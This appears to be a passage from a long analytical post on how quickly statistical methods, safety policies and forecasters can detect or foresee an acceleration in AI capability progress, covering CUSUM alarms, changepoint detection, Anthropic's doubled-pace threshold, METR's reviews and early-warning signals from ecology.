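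| 5 | 168 | 178 | 178 | 20 |

Company B doubles its pace, but the frontier speeds up by only a third, because company A had already raised it. METR's figures of 1.9 for Anthropic alone and 1.4 for all developers fit this pattern well. The frontier's slope also changes a year after company B's, when B takes the lead.

Company revenues show a similar effect. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. Total growth sped up mainly because Anthropic's share of the total rose.

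Some evidence counts against nostalgebraist's explanation. Anthropic was already getting gains from later training by February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 7 AECI points above its predecessor with almost the same pretraining loss, though the company could still have increased reinforcement learning much more later that year. TasteVal's break is harder to explain this way, because its trend includes OpenAI's models and starts with one released more than a year after OpenAI's first reasoning models. METR's attribution to AI is also evidence against a delayed version of the 2024 speed-up, but outsiders can't weigh the redacted material.

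The objection is therefore strong against the claim that the whole industry has doubled its pace again, but weaker against METR's finding about Anthropic. It matters less to someone planning safeguards, because if Anthropic has the lead and keeps its new rate, the frontier will advance at that rate even if the cause was Anthropic's late adoption of an old technique.

### A jump followed by a milder slope

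Anthropic's progress since late 2025 may instead combine a jump in level with a smaller change in slope. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) had Opus 5.5 redraw METR's graph of AECI scores with different trend lines. A jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fit the data quite well. Because AI help takes time to affect the next model, dprkay also tried starting the new slope ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, and the new slope was then 1.69 times the old one.

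By a rough calculation, the jump could explain about two fifths of the speedup. The recent trend in METR's graph is about 29 points a year, so the old one must have been about 15. A year at the old rate plus a jump of 5.8 points would give 21 points, or 1.4 times the old pace. The remaining 8 or so of the extra 14 points would have to come from a faster slope.

If the slope rose by a factor of 1.9 and stays there, the AECI will gain about 29 points in the coming year. If the slope rose by a factor of 1.63 and the rest was a one-time jump, it will gain about 24 or 25. After a year, anyone who mistakes the second case for the first will have a forecast that runs more than two months ahead of actual progress.

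METR's evidence on compute makes the jump somewhat puzzling. A larger model family should need more training compute, but dprkay infers that Mythos Preview was in line with the compute trend of Opus 4.5 and 4.6. If so, the later Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were well below that trend, and much of the gap between them and Mythos Preview came from holding back compute on Opus.

Without the Mythos models, the trend is even steeper, at 34.8 points a year. The Opus line started lower, but at these rates it would soon cross the Mythos line, so one of the two trends has to change. Anthropic could be training the smaller models on the output of the larger ones (distillation), which would let the smaller models catch up quickly for a while. Dprkay's best guess is that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached double only recently. The error bars on the scores are wide enough to allow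 several of these shapes, including a smooth curve or a single straight line.

### Two years of pretraining gains at once

One possible explanation for OpenAI's loss does not involve help from AI. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model codenamed Spud as two years of research coming to fruition together. Spud dates from about March 2026, close to the break in METR's fit. With a working method and a large stock of unused computing power, OpenAI could then have trained several larger models in quick succession. The schedule is feasible, since outside estimates suggest the biggest training runs take three to four months and gw allows five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra.

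Gw considers this the null hypothesis and faults METR's analysis for leaving it out. Anthropic's curve gives it some support. If the break at OpenAI came mostly from a backlog, a company without one should show a smaller break, and METR found a smaller break at Anthropic. Anyone who attributes the break to AI assistance alone would have to explain why it helped OpenAI's pretraining so much more than Anthropic's.

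If the backlog explanation is right and OpenAI has only been catching up, the yearly fall in its loss should shrink from 0.156 to near its average since GPT-3.5, which is about 0.05 including the recent drop, once the delayed gains run out. The break would then turn out to have been a level jump spread over several releases. This had not happened by November 2026. OpenAI's next internal model, which METR left out of its fit, had a clearly lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra. However, one more large training run would produce the same result, so the backlog may not have run out yet.

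## How soon after a break can the data show it?

An analyst studying a past break has data from both sides of it, but a developer deciding whether to bring forward a safeguard has only the first few scores after it. Methods for the developer's situation check for a change each time a new score arrives, and they all trade speed against reliability. An alarm that responds to small deviations will often go off when nothing has changed, and requiring more evidence delays detection.

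### Adding up deviations from the trend

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed a method for noticing when a factory's production process had gone wrong. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of how far recent results have strayed from what the analyst expected:

S_n = max(0, S_(n−1) + z_n − k)

For the nth AI release, z_n is the distance of its score above the old trend line, divided by the standard deviation of the noise. With each release, the analyst adds z_n to a running total and subtracts an allowance, k, so that ordinary noise doesn't build up. If the total would become negative, the analyst resets it to zero. The alarm goes off when the total exceeds a chosen level, h.

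Suppose the invented index has been rising by 15 points a year with a noise of 2 points, and a new model comes out every two months. The analyst sets k at 0.5 and h at 4. Just after one release, the pace doubles to 30 points a year. The next model scores 2.5 points above the old line, or 1.25 noise units, so the total becomes 1.25 − 0.5 = 0.75. The table continues the calculation and compares it with a one-time jump of 5 points, leaving out the random noise in both cases:

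| Release after the break | Points above old trend, doubled pace | CUSUM total | Points above old trend, 5-point jump | CUSUM total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (2 months) | 2.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 2 |
| Second (4 months) | 5 | 2.75 | 5 | 4 |
| Third (6 months) | 7.5 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Fourth (8 months) | 10 | 10.5 | 5 | 8 |

In both cases the alarm goes off at the third release, with the same total. The alarm shows that something has changed, but not whether progress is now faster or has only shifted upwards once.

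To tell a jump from a new slope, the analyst can compare how probable the scores are under the best-fitting version of each. If the pace really doubled and the scores lie exactly on the new line, they are about 5 times as probable under a new slope as under a jump by the third release, and about 50 times by the fourth. A real jump takes longer to recognise. The scores are then only 4 times as probable under a jump as under a new slope at the third release, 8 times at the fourth and 37 times at the sixth, a year after the break, because a modest increase in slope can look like a constant lead for a while. This calculation assumes that the analyst knows when the break happened; otherwise, both cases take longer.

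### The price of a faster alarm

If nothing has changed, noise will eventually set off the alarm anyway. The next table uses standard results for the CUSUM with an allowance of 0.5 and six releases a year:

| Alarm level | Average time to a false alarm | Delay, doubled pace | Delay, 5-point jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 years | 4 months | 4 months |
| 3 | 20 years | 6 months | 4 months |
| 4 | 56 years | 6 months | 6 months |
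| 5 | 155 years | 6 months | 6 months |

Each step up in the alarm level makes false alarms about three times rarer and delays detection by at most one release. This trade-off is worthwhile only because a doubled pace is such a large change. If progress sped up by 30%, the alarm at level 4 would take a year to go off.

The false-alarm figures also hold only if the analyst knows the old trend exactly. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the ECI's rate since the 2024 break runs from 13 to 18 points a year. Suppose the analyst of the invented index assumes a rate of 15, but the true rate is 18. The scores drift away from the assumed line and set off the alarm at the eighth release, even though the trend hasn't changed. With so short a record, an error in the baseline is a more likely cause of a false alarm than an unlucky run of noise. The analyst can allow for this error by widening the expected range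 of future scores, but that delays the detection of a real break.

### A running probability of a break

A CUSUM alarm is either on or off. Someone choosing between a cheap precaution and an expensive one may prefer a probability, which is what a method published by Ryan Adams and David MacKay in 2007 provides. In Bayesian online changepoint detection, the analyst tracks the run length, the number of observations since the last break. After each new score, the current run has either continued or ended:

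- weight of a run that continues = its previous weight × (1 − H) × how well it predicted the new score
- weight of a new run = total previous weight × H × how well a fresh start predicts the new score

The hazard, H, is the assumed chance of a break before each release. Dividing each weight by the total turns the weights into probabilities. Hamilton's filter works in much the same way but moves between a fixed list of regimes. In this method, each new run can have new values, so the analyst doesn't have to specify the fast regime in advance.

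For the 5-point jump, suppose that a new run places the scores at some new, constant distance from the old trend, and that before seeing any data the analyst gives this distance a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 6 points. The probability that a break has occurred then depends on the hazard:

| Release after the jump | Break expected every 20 releases (H = 5%) | Break expected every 200 releases (H = 0.5%) |
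|---|---|---|
| First | 22% | 3% |
| Second | 83% | 31% |
| Third | 99% | 89% |

After the second release, the two analysts would probably disagree about whether to act. After the third they nearly agree, so for a jump this large, their different assumptions change when they detect it by about one release. The method also estimates when the break happened. After the third release, the first analyst assigns a 91% probability that the break came just before the first of the three.

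The example is easier than a real case because it considers only jumps. An analyst who also wants to detect changes in slope has to fit a trend within every run, and estimating a trend takes more points than estimating an average.

### A test on simulated AI models

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) tests how quickly an index like the ECI could reveal an acceleration. Ho and colleagues simulated many AI models, for example 600 over ten years, whose capability rose at a constant rate until a set date and then faster. Each simulated model took a random quarter of the available benchmarks. Using only the benchmark scores, as a real analyst would have to, the researchers estimated each model's capability and fitted two joined lines to the frontier to find the date of the break. They declared an acceleration if the second slope exceeded the first by more than a set ratio.

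When noise was moderate and all models sped up together, the method detected a doubled pace within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter did. The researchers were surprised that the size of the acceleration made little difference. The method detected an eightfold speed-up hardly any sooner than a twofold one.

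The method is prone to false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, it still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. False alarms are likely because the slope after a recent break is estimated from very few models, and searching for the break date makes them more likely still.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that progress doubles in pace during the period an analyst is watching, and that the method never misses a real doubling. With a false-alarm rate of 38%, 1,000 such periods would produce 100 true alarms and 342 false ones, so only 23% of alarms would be correct. That share would be 44% at the lowest false-alarm rate in the simulations and 17% at the highest. An alarm would still raise the probability of a doubling from 10% to 23%, which may justify a closer look. Ho and colleagues recommend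 using the method in this way, to flag cases for further investigation. They call the method "fairly *ad hoc*" and suggest that sequential methods, which include the CUSUM, might do better.

Epoch AI told a wider audience that the simulations could "reliably detect" a doubling within two to three months, but left out the rate of false alarms. It did warn that a real acceleration might be gradual, whereas the test used a sharp break.

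When Ho and colleagues ran the procedure on real scores, it found a break in April 2024 with a ratio of 1.95. Their threshold was 2, so the procedure would not have flagged the clearest acceleration in the record. A fixed threshold is arbitrary, since nobody would prepare differently for a speed-up of 1.95 than for one of 2.

A six-month lag between finishing models and releasing them would stretch the two to three months to eight or nine.

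### How fast do economists recognise a recession?

Economists have long tried to detect regime changes as they happen. The NBER committee that dates US recessions waits until it is unlikely to need to revise its decision. It dated the start of the 1990–91 recession after that recession was already over. It announced the start of the 2001 recession in the month the recession ended, and did not confirm the end until July 2003. In December 2008, it announced that a recession had begun in December 2007.

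Marcelle Chauvet and Jeremy Piger tested in 2008 whether formal rules could do better. They collected monthly figures on employment, industrial production, sales and income as they stood at the time, before later revisions, and simulated dating recessions month by month over about 30 years. One of their two methods used a Markov-switching model. They declared a recession once the model's estimated probability of one had stayed above 80% for three months, deliberately accepting a delay to avoid false alarms.

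Both methods identified the official turning points accurately and raised no false alarms. They detected the ends of recessions much sooner than the committee had, but had no similar advantage in detecting the beginnings. Formal methods can therefore work in real time, though even a good one needs several months of data and may not beat careful experts when a warning would be most useful.

AI analysts have a harder task because they have less data. Chauvet and Piger had four monthly series and earlier recessions to learn from, while a chart of AI records gains a few useful points a year and contains one well-established change of pace. Using unrevised data matters for AI too, because Epoch AI and METR both revise the scores of old models. A detection method that works on today's scores might have failed on the scores analysts had at the time.

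The actual delays for AI have been similar to those for recessions. Ho and colleagues reported the 2024 break about 20 months after its estimated date, though they note that METR had already pointed to a possible acceleration in time horizons. OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall faster in about February 2026, and the public learned of it in November. OpenAI could see its own losses throughout, so most of that second delay came from disclosing the change rather than detecting it.

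### Anthropic's threshold of a doubled pace

Anthropic has made the detection of an acceleration part of its safety rules. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards the company will apply as its models become more capable. Cotra summarises the version in effect since July 2026, in which the threshold for dramatic acceleration has two parts:

1. The company observes, or expects, overall capabilities progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research.
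2. The increase is plausibly due to AI automating that research, rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

The wording avoids some of the delay. The first part includes progress that Anthropic expects, so the company doesn't have to wait for a series of releases if its internal evidence already points to a doubling. The second part requires only that AI be a plausible cause, which is much easier to establish than AI's exact contribution.

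Analysts can still disagree about the baseline. If an index now rises by 30 points a year, a baseline of 15 gives a ratio of 2, but a baseline of 17 gives less than 1.8. The policy's phrase "fastest sustained rate" favours a high baseline, and the analyst has to decide how many months count as sustained. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a time before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it is.

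Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August says that the company has updated its threshold for the automation of AI research since its previous report, in February. The February report argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research in any field was very low. METR (2026) agreed with this conclusion in its review but found the evidence inadequate. Part of the evidence was a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and the summary of its results counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the report overlooked how much AI might speed up research before it could automate all of it, and asked for more leading indicators, which are measures that change before the main effect arrives.

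METR agreed anyway, partly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, such as METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. Such evidence can show that a past decision turned out well, but a company doesn't have it when deciding whether to release a model.

### From "not yet" to "may imminently"

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), from the cybersecurity blog ai.rud.is, observes that by August Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less conviction because its best task-based tests had saturated. Estimates of how fast AI is progressing become more important when tests can no longer show what a model is unable to do.

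The public version of the report said AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less certain in the private version that METR read. Its central estimate was just below 2. It thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

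No realistic amount of benchmark data could settle whether the true factor is 1.97 or 2. The invented index has six releases a year and a noise of 2 points. If the analyst knows the old rate of 15 points a year exactly and the pace has doubled, a year of releases gives a 95% range of about 1.6 to 2.4 for the ratio. Two years narrow it to between 1.87 and 2.13. Distinguishing 1.97 from 2 with the same confidence would take more than five years of steady progress at the new rate. "Not yet by a factor of 2" may have reported the central estimate accurately, but it made the comparison seem more precise to the public than the evidence allowed.

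METR took until 5 November 2026 to publish its finding that the models of 15 July had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold. In the same review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from those models were low. These judgments are compatible because an early-warning threshold is supposed to trigger before the danger is high. On the same day, METR released its estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled.

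Anthropic wrote in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, according to Cotra. Cotra reads METR's assessment and the policy to mean that the company has already crossed it. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much.

Nearly four months passed between the date of the July models and METR's public review. At the recent pace of about 29 AECI points a year, Anthropic's best score would rise by about 9 points in that time, a gain that used to take seven months. During an acceleration, a review this slow describes models that the company has already surpassed.

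### Limits on a level instead of a speed

OpenAI's Pachocki proposed shared safety limits based partly on pretraining loss. These avoid part of the difficulty because they depend on how capable the newest model is, so applying them doesn't require estimating a slope, choosing a baseline or working out how much of the change AI has caused.

Detecting that the index has passed a given level is much easier than measuring its pace, which is still imprecisely estimated after a year. Suppose a safeguard has to be in place when the invented index reaches 160. With a noise of 2 points, one reading of 163.3 is enough for 95% confidence that a model has passed the limit. At 15 points a year, the index reaches 163.3 less than three months after crossing 160, and at double that pace it takes half as long.

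A developer can also calculate loss during training, months before a model's release, and the random error is small when the loss is measured on a large body of text. In principle, this could remove most of the delay.

Kaplan questions whether loss is the right thing to monitor. An alarm based on loss would not have gone off between GPT-4o and o3, one of the largest changes on record, and developers could easily evade it. A limit on loss would also push them towards more reinforcement learning. These objections are strong against a limit that uses loss alone, but weaker against Pachocki's combination of loss with other measurements. However, those other measurements would have to catch everything that happens after pretraining, and they would be as noisy and prone to saturation as ordinary benchmarks.

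A limit on a level also doesn't show how soon developers will reach the next limit. If they plan a year of preparation between two limits 15 points apart and the pace doubles, they have only six months. A rule based on levels could deal with this by making developers stop at each limit until they are ready, however quickly they reached it. If the rule only requires them to start preparing at each limit, they also need an estimate of the pace.

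More direct measures of AI's role in research could help with both kinds of limit. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of Anthropic's research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents and how the company divides its compute. Some of these measures could change before benchmark scores do, because models have to help with research before that research can produce a better model. Anthropic also plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company and check the figures, which would help most with the delays that come from disclosure.

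### What should a threshold do while the answer is unclear?

A policy has to specify what the company does when the best estimate is close to the threshold and the uncertainty covers both sides. This default can matter more than where the threshold is set. Noisy data will delay the response if the company can wait until someone shows that it has crossed the threshold, but will bring the response forward if the company has to act unless it can rule out a crossing.

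METR's main estimate for Anthropic, for example, is 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Treating the interval as a probability distribution gives roughly a 40% chance that the true factor is above 2. With the same data and the same threshold of 2, a rule that waits for 95% confidence that the factor is above the threshold would treat it as uncrossed, while a rule that requires 95% confidence that the factor is below it would have triggered action well before the estimate reached 1.9.

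Which default is better depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes:

act if the probability of a crossing > cost of a needless response ÷ (cost of a needless response + cost of a missed crossing)

If a missed crossing is nine times as bad as a needless response, the company should act once the probability of a crossing reaches 10%. If the two errors are equally bad, it should wait until the probability reaches 50%. A 40% probability would justify acting in the first case but not the second. The harms are hard to measure, but writing down estimates would at least make the disagreement explicit. A company that declines to act at 40% implies that a needless response would be at least two thirds as bad as a missed crossing.

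The formula also shows why a policy should not rely on a single threshold with a single response. Extra monitoring, an outside review or a faster schedule for safeguards is a relatively light burden and easy to reverse, so even a small probability of a speed-up justifies it. Stopping the training of stronger models is a much heavier burden for a developer, and a needless pause could give the lead to a less careful competitor. A policy could require the lighter steps once a speed-up of 2 is plausible, and reserve the heavier ones for when it is probable or when other evidence suggests that the models themselves are dangerous.

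Davidson (2025), in *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, argues for a stricter rule. Developers should start measuring the warning signs of AI-driven acceleration immediately, and any developer that sees them should pause unless it already has protective measures in place. The argument is that an acceleration that feeds on itself leaves less time after each delay. The rule also gives developers a reason to prepare early, because a company with its safeguards ready would not have to pause for a false alarm. The main difficulty is how often false alarms would occur. A developer using a method like the one in the simulations, which gave false alarms in 38% of uneventful periods, would soon face strong pressure to ignore the warnings or loosen the rule.

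Anthropic's response in August was milder. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company saw signs of acceleration and had no plan to release an internal model that appeared stronger than its best public one, but was not slowing development broadly. Holding back a release protects the public from misuse but does little about the risk that the threshold concerns, because a model can speed up research inside the company without being released.

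The default also matters more as models saturate the tests. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* quotes Anthropic's admission that it "is becoming increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models have crossed thresholds for AI research. That difficulty is a reason to act if the rule is to act unless a crossing can be ruled out. If the rule is instead to wait for proof, saturated tests make action harder to trigger just as models are becoming more capable.

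A deadline can keep an unclear estimate from postponing a decision indefinitely. The policy could allow a few months for gathering better evidence, with the least burdensome precautions already in force, and then require the company either to show that the pace is below the threshold or to proceed as if it had crossed it. The length of this period can be based on the invented index, where six to eight months of releases are usually enough to notice a doubled pace and distinguish it from a small jump, and waiting longer for a precise ratio gains little. An outside reviewer with access to internal scores could start this period earlier than the public data would allow.

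## Can a break be foreseen?

If a safeguard takes a year to build, a warning that comes six months after progress speeds up is too late. Foreseeing a break would require some sign that appears while the old regime still holds. Ecologists and climate scientists have searched for such signs in lakes, fish stocks and ice cores, and AI researchers have begun to look for them in training runs. Forecasters try to judge from all the available evidence whether the pace will change.

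### Slow recovery near a tipping point

Some systems have a tipping point, at which a small push moves them into a different state, as when a clear lake turns murky. In *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009), Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues argue that very different systems show similar symptoms as they approach a tipping point. The forces that return the system to its equilibrium weaken, so it recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances, an effect called critical slowing down.

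Scheffer and colleagues describe the effect with a simple equation:

y_(n+1) = a × y_n + s × e_n

Here y_n is the system's distance from equilibrium at observation n, e_n is a random disturbance with a standard deviation of 1, and s is the typical size of the disturbances. The value a is the share of a deviation that remains at the next observation. It is also the autocorrelation, meaning the correlation between neighbouring observations. The variance of the fluctuations is then:

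variance = s² ÷ (1 − a²)

| a | Share of a disturbance left after five observations | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 1.33 s² |
| 0.9 | 59% | 5.3 s² |
| 0.99 | 95% | 50 s² |

When the autocorrelation a rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance roughly quadruples even if the disturbances stay the same size, because old disturbances haven't faded when new ones arrive. An analyst can therefore watch for rising autocorrelation and variance without knowing what is pushing the system towards its tipping point. Some systems also flicker between the two states before they settle in the new one.

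Climate records and a lake experiment both provide evidence for these early-warning signals. Scheffer and colleagues cite an analysis that found rising autocorrelation before each of eight abrupt climate changes in the distant past. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) describes an experiment in which researchers gradually added predatory fish to a lake over three years and left a neighbouring lake alone for comparison. Warning signals appeared in the first lake more than a year before its food web had finished changing.

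### False alarms and shifts without warning

A signal that often appears before a shift may also appear when no shift is coming. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, measured both kinds of error. They took three datasets, fitted one model of a stable system and one of a system nearing a tipping point to each, and simulated 500 new series from every model. They then set each method to raise false alarms in 5% of the stable series and counted how many of the others it caught:

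| Data | Observations | Caught by rising variance | Caught by comparing the two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 61% |
| Water fleas in a laboratory | 16 | 5% | 34% |
| Antarctic ice core | 121 | 5.4% | 100% |

On the last two datasets, rising variance did about as well as choosing 5% of the series at random. Comparing the models worked much better, but the test was favourable because the simulated series came from the same models that the method compares.

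Historical examples can make the signals look more reliable than they are. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012), Boettiger and Hastings simulated animal populations in constant conditions, with nothing pushing them towards a tipping point. By chance, 266 populations still collapsed. Variance and autocorrelation tended to rise before these collapses, because a chance collapse requires a rapid run of losses, which looks like slow recovery. A researcher who collected famous collapses and checked for signals before each one would have counted many of these cases as successful warnings.

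The ecologist John Drake replied that the pattern might then help to predict chance collapses. In response, Boettiger and Hastings (2013) showed in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* that the same pattern appears before large fluctuations in a system with only one stable state, which has no other state to tip into. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identified classes of systems that always show the signals but never have a critical transition.

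Other shifts come without warning. An outside shock can push a healthy system into another state, as when a fishing fleet suddenly doubles its catch. The conditions driving a shift can also change too quickly for a gradual trend to develop.

In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) tested the method on honeybee colonies. In their models, a colony collapses once the death rate of its foraging bees passes a threshold, and it should recover more slowly from disturbances beforehand. The expected trends appeared in temperature records from real hives, but they were poor at separating the colonies that later collapsed from those that survived. A fall in average temperature separated them slightly better.

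### Do AI trends meet the conditions?

Proverbio and colleagues ask whether a system can have the right kind of tipping point, whether anyone can detect the warning signal in the available data, and whether that signal then predicts the shift. Even the first two questions are hard to answer from charts of AI capability.

The theory describes a system that stays near an equilibrium and returns to it after a disturbance. But the frontier of AI capability keeps rising, and each record stands until a better model beats it, so the frontier's autocorrelation is close to 1 whether or not a break is coming. An analyst could study deviations from a fitted trend instead, but those depend on the choice of trend, and nothing obviously pulls a new model's score back towards that trend.

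The data are also too sparse to reliably detect a rise in autocorrelation. Epoch AI found the 2024 break using 17 record-setting models. If the true autocorrelation is 0.5, an estimate from eight models has a standard error of roughly 0.3, so even a rise from 0.5 to 0.9 between the first eight and the last eight could easily be chance. Reducing that error to 0.05 would take about 300 observations at equal intervals. But developers release models at irregular times, and Boettiger and Hastings warn that filling the gaps by interpolation creates autocorrelation that wasn't in the data.

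The likely causes of a break in AI progress also make it hard to foresee. A new training method resembles an outside shock more than a slow approach to a threshold. An acceleration driven by AI research assistants could build up gradually, but rising variance in benchmark scores would be a very indirect sign of it.

Training runs are a better match because a developer can record thousands of evenly spaced measurements. But the most successful methods so far still rely on specific knowledge of the ability or its mechanism, much as someone might have tracked the range of aircraft to predict a jump in the speed of Atlantic crossings.

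### Fine-tuning today's models to predict tomorrow's

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell et al., 2024) studies models that are too weak to perform a task from just a few examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning such a model on the task can bring out the ability early. With more fine-tuning data, the ability appears in even weaker models, and the paper uses this regular shift to estimate when it will appear without fine-tuning.

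In a hypothetical example, models fine-tuned on 10,000 examples begin to succeed once their pretraining loss falls to 2.6. With 1,000 examples the threshold is 2.45, and with 100 it is 2.3. Each tenfold cut in data lowers the threshold by 0.15. If this continues, a model that sees ten examples, about as many as a prompt might contain, should begin to succeed at a loss of 2.15. A developer can make this forecast before anyone has trained a model with a loss that low.

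Snell and colleagues tested the idea on benchmarks where larger models were already known to succeed, including MMLU and GSM8K. In some cases they correctly predicted whether models with up to four times as much training compute would have the ability. For a developer whose training compute triples every year, that is about 15 months ahead, which would be enough time to prepare many safeguards.

The method works only if someone has already thought of the ability, written a test for it and collected training examples. It could warn of a known danger, such as skill at a particular kind of cyberattack, but not of one that nobody has imagined. Because it predicts what a better base model will do, it could also miss a change like the arrival of reasoning models.

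Related methods have similar limits. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that measures small models' performance finely enough to reveal progress that ordinary scores miss, but its developers tested it only on models with up to 2.4 billion parameters. Another method uses easier tasks, on which small models already differ, to predict how larger models will do on the hard task.

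### Warning signs inside a training run

Baherwani and colleagues found that when an ability appears varies with the random seed, so a forecast for a particular run has to use measurements from that run. Howe (2026) did this in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* for induction, the skill of continuing a repeated sequence. The attention head that attends to the previous token has to form before induction can appear, so Howe used it as the warning sign.

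Howe trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their random seeds. They learned induction after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps. One rule gave a warning when a head's attention to the previous token passed a fixed level, typically 975 steps before the ability appeared. Runs with earlier warnings almost always learned induction earlier (rank correlation 0.977). A rule based on the training loss had the same correlation but gave only 50 steps of warning, so it mostly detected the change as it happened.

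The study is unusually careful about false alarms. Howe built 15 runs in which induction could not develop, either because the training text contained no repetition or because the network had only one layer, and the alarm went off in none of them. Howe then fixed the rule before testing it on two new setups. Induction developed within the predicted 300-step window in 10 of 10 runs with a wider network and 9 of 10 with a new artificial language.

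Howe also tried to break the rule. In a language where looking at the previous token was useful for its own sake, the alarm went off in all ten runs that could not learn induction. Requiring an early sign of the behaviour as well as the attention pattern removed these false alarms. Changing the training settings caused a different problem, because halving the learning rate made the wait after the alarm more than twice as long. A proportional rule worked better:

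step at which the ability appears ≈ 1.19 × step of the alarm

The alarm comes about 84% of the way to the step at which the ability appears, so an alarm at step 5,000 would mean that the ability is due at about step 5,950. This rule was right in all five runs of another blind test. If an ability appears 60 days into a long training run, the developer would get about nine days of warning, which is long enough to pause the run or prepare a test but far too short to build a major safeguard.

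Events happen in the same order in larger public models. A saved copy of OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2, already had the attention pattern after 1 billion tokens of training but could not yet do induction. The next copy Howe examined, at 21 billion tokens, could do induction.

All of this depends on knowing the mechanism beforehand, and nobody knows it for abilities like long-term planning or deception. In Howe's experiments on grokking, the forecaster that best avoided false alarms under ordinary training no longer gave advance warning when Howe changed the training method. A change of regime in AI development is likely to involve new training methods, so a monitor's good record in the old regime may mean little in the new one.

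### Todd's indicators, half a year later

Leading indicators don't require knowledge of a mechanism. In spring 2026, Todd listed five things to watch over the next three months to find out whether Claude Mythos Preview marked the start of an acceleration. Later evidence on four of them is mixed:

| Indicator | In spring 2026 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon at 80% success | 6 hours for Mythos Preview would mean six months of progress in two | The best horizon reached 3 hours in April |
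| Next big releases | Another model above the trend would suggest an acceleration | Claude Fable 5 was close to the ECI trend in June, and no model beat it that summer |
| Revenue | Anthropic's was growing 81-fold a year, annualised | OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion a year by July |
| Researcher speed-up | Fourfold according to Anthropic's staff, 1.6-fold according to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research | METR attributed most of Anthropic's roughly doubled pace to AI |

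METR later estimated that Anthropic's acceleration began in October 2025. If so, it was already under way when Todd drew up the list, and the indicators could help detect it but not foresee it. Even then, someone who checked the releases after three months would probably have concluded that nothing had changed.

Revenue is ambiguous too. It beat most forecasts, but in October Todd thought a personal forecast of $225 billion for the end of the year might be too high. To go from $100 billion in July to $225 billion in December, revenue would have to grow at a rate of six- or sevenfold a year, slower than the eightfold rate of early 2026. Revenue also depends on prices, sales and the supply of chips, and usually rises after a model improves.

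The fifth indicator, the price of renting computing power, had risen 30% in four months after years of falling by about 30% a year. Todd reasons that if AI workers become more valuable, companies will pay more for the chips that run them. A graphics processor that cost $2 an hour could run about ten workers at the level of GPT-5, so prices had plenty of room to rise. But a chip shortage would also raise prices, even if AI had not improved.

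How much AI speeds up researchers is arguably the best leading indicator, but it is also the hardest to measure. In spring, Todd favoured Greenblatt's estimate, which implied that AI help made overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. Todd also doubted that this help explained Mythos Preview.

The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends following several imperfect indicators at once, and suggests deciding in advance which events should force a review of plans. Examples include an AI system completing several-week software projects by itself and AI automating more than half of AI research. Language models drafted most of the report under human direction.

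### How good have forecasters been?

*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that events the leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months.

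| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd: 32%, higher than most | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | Todd: 23%, well above the average forecaster | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
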